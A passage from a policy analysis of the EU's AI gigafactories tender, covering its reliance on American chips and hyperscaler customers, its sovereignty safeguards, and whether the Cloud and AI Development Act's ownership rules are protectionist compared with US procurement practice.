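The gigafactories will depend on American hardware. *EU launches AI gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* reports that the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm after the Turnberry trade deal, so that consortia could get chips. It also says sites may buy from suppliers in Europe or "likeminded countries". A letter of intent would not stop Washington from restricting exports, as Trump threatened to do in August 2025.

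Supporters can reply that an installed chip keeps working after a political quarrel, whereas a provider can close a cloud account overnight. But a site that could not replace its chips would fall behind within a few years.

American companies may also be the main customers. The tender lets hyperscalers act as anchor customers, large buyers whose early commitment helps a site to borrow. They can keep control of the capacity they rent, and the services they sell from it need not meet the site's sovereignty conditions. Open Future cites the Commission's estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google will account for about 65 percent of demand for European data centres by 2028. It adds that American funds already finance much of the construction.

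European AI companies noticed the risk early. The European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (March 2026), a letter on behalf of more than 3,000 companies, asked EuroHPC and the Commission to protect European sovereignty when they chose the sites. As safeguards, the final tender requires each site to screen all its users, including the hyperscalers' customers, and to have a European-controlled set of cloud and AI software running by its fourth year. A public board must approve changes of ownership, and a bidder that relies on a few large customers must explain how it will attract others.

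These conditions protect control of the building and its operations, but they cannot ensure that European companies use most of the chips. A site that rented 70 percent of its capacity to Microsoft could comply, and Europe would have helped to finance another data centre for an American cloud. Banning such customers, however, would weaken the EU's bargaining position in the tender, because Höttges and his investors already think it guarantees too little income. If public bodies bought more of the capacity, the sites would need hyperscalers less, but taxpayers would pay more.

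### Buying European

The Commission usually answers the charge of protectionism by saying that its rules apply to every company. That answer is fairly convincing for the Digital Markets Act but weak for the Cloud and AI Development Act, which is meant to increase the use of European cloud services and whose stricter levels depend on who controls a provider. An American company could meet every technical requirement and still lose a contract because of where it is headquartered.

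The Commission can argue that the provider's home country is itself the risk, because an American company remains subject to the CLOUD Act however it behaves. On this view, an ownership condition is more like a safety requirement than a favour to local industry.

The United States does much the same. The Buy American Act of 1933 favours domestic goods in federal purchases, and the US Defense Department generally requires contractors to keep its cloud data in the country. Both sides have agreed to international rules on government procurement that allow exceptions for security.

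Those exceptions would cover a defence ministry's files far more easily than a school's email. The strength of the protectionism charge will therefore depend on how many contracts governments place at the stricter levels. The security argument is strong if they use those levels for a small number of sensitive systems, but if they use them for most public software, the law will work as a subsidy for European providers, with the cost hidden in the budgets of hospitals and councils. Such broad use would also give the US government a better case for retaliation than it has had against the competition and platform rules, and European companies with large American sales, such as SAP, would probably be among the first hurt.
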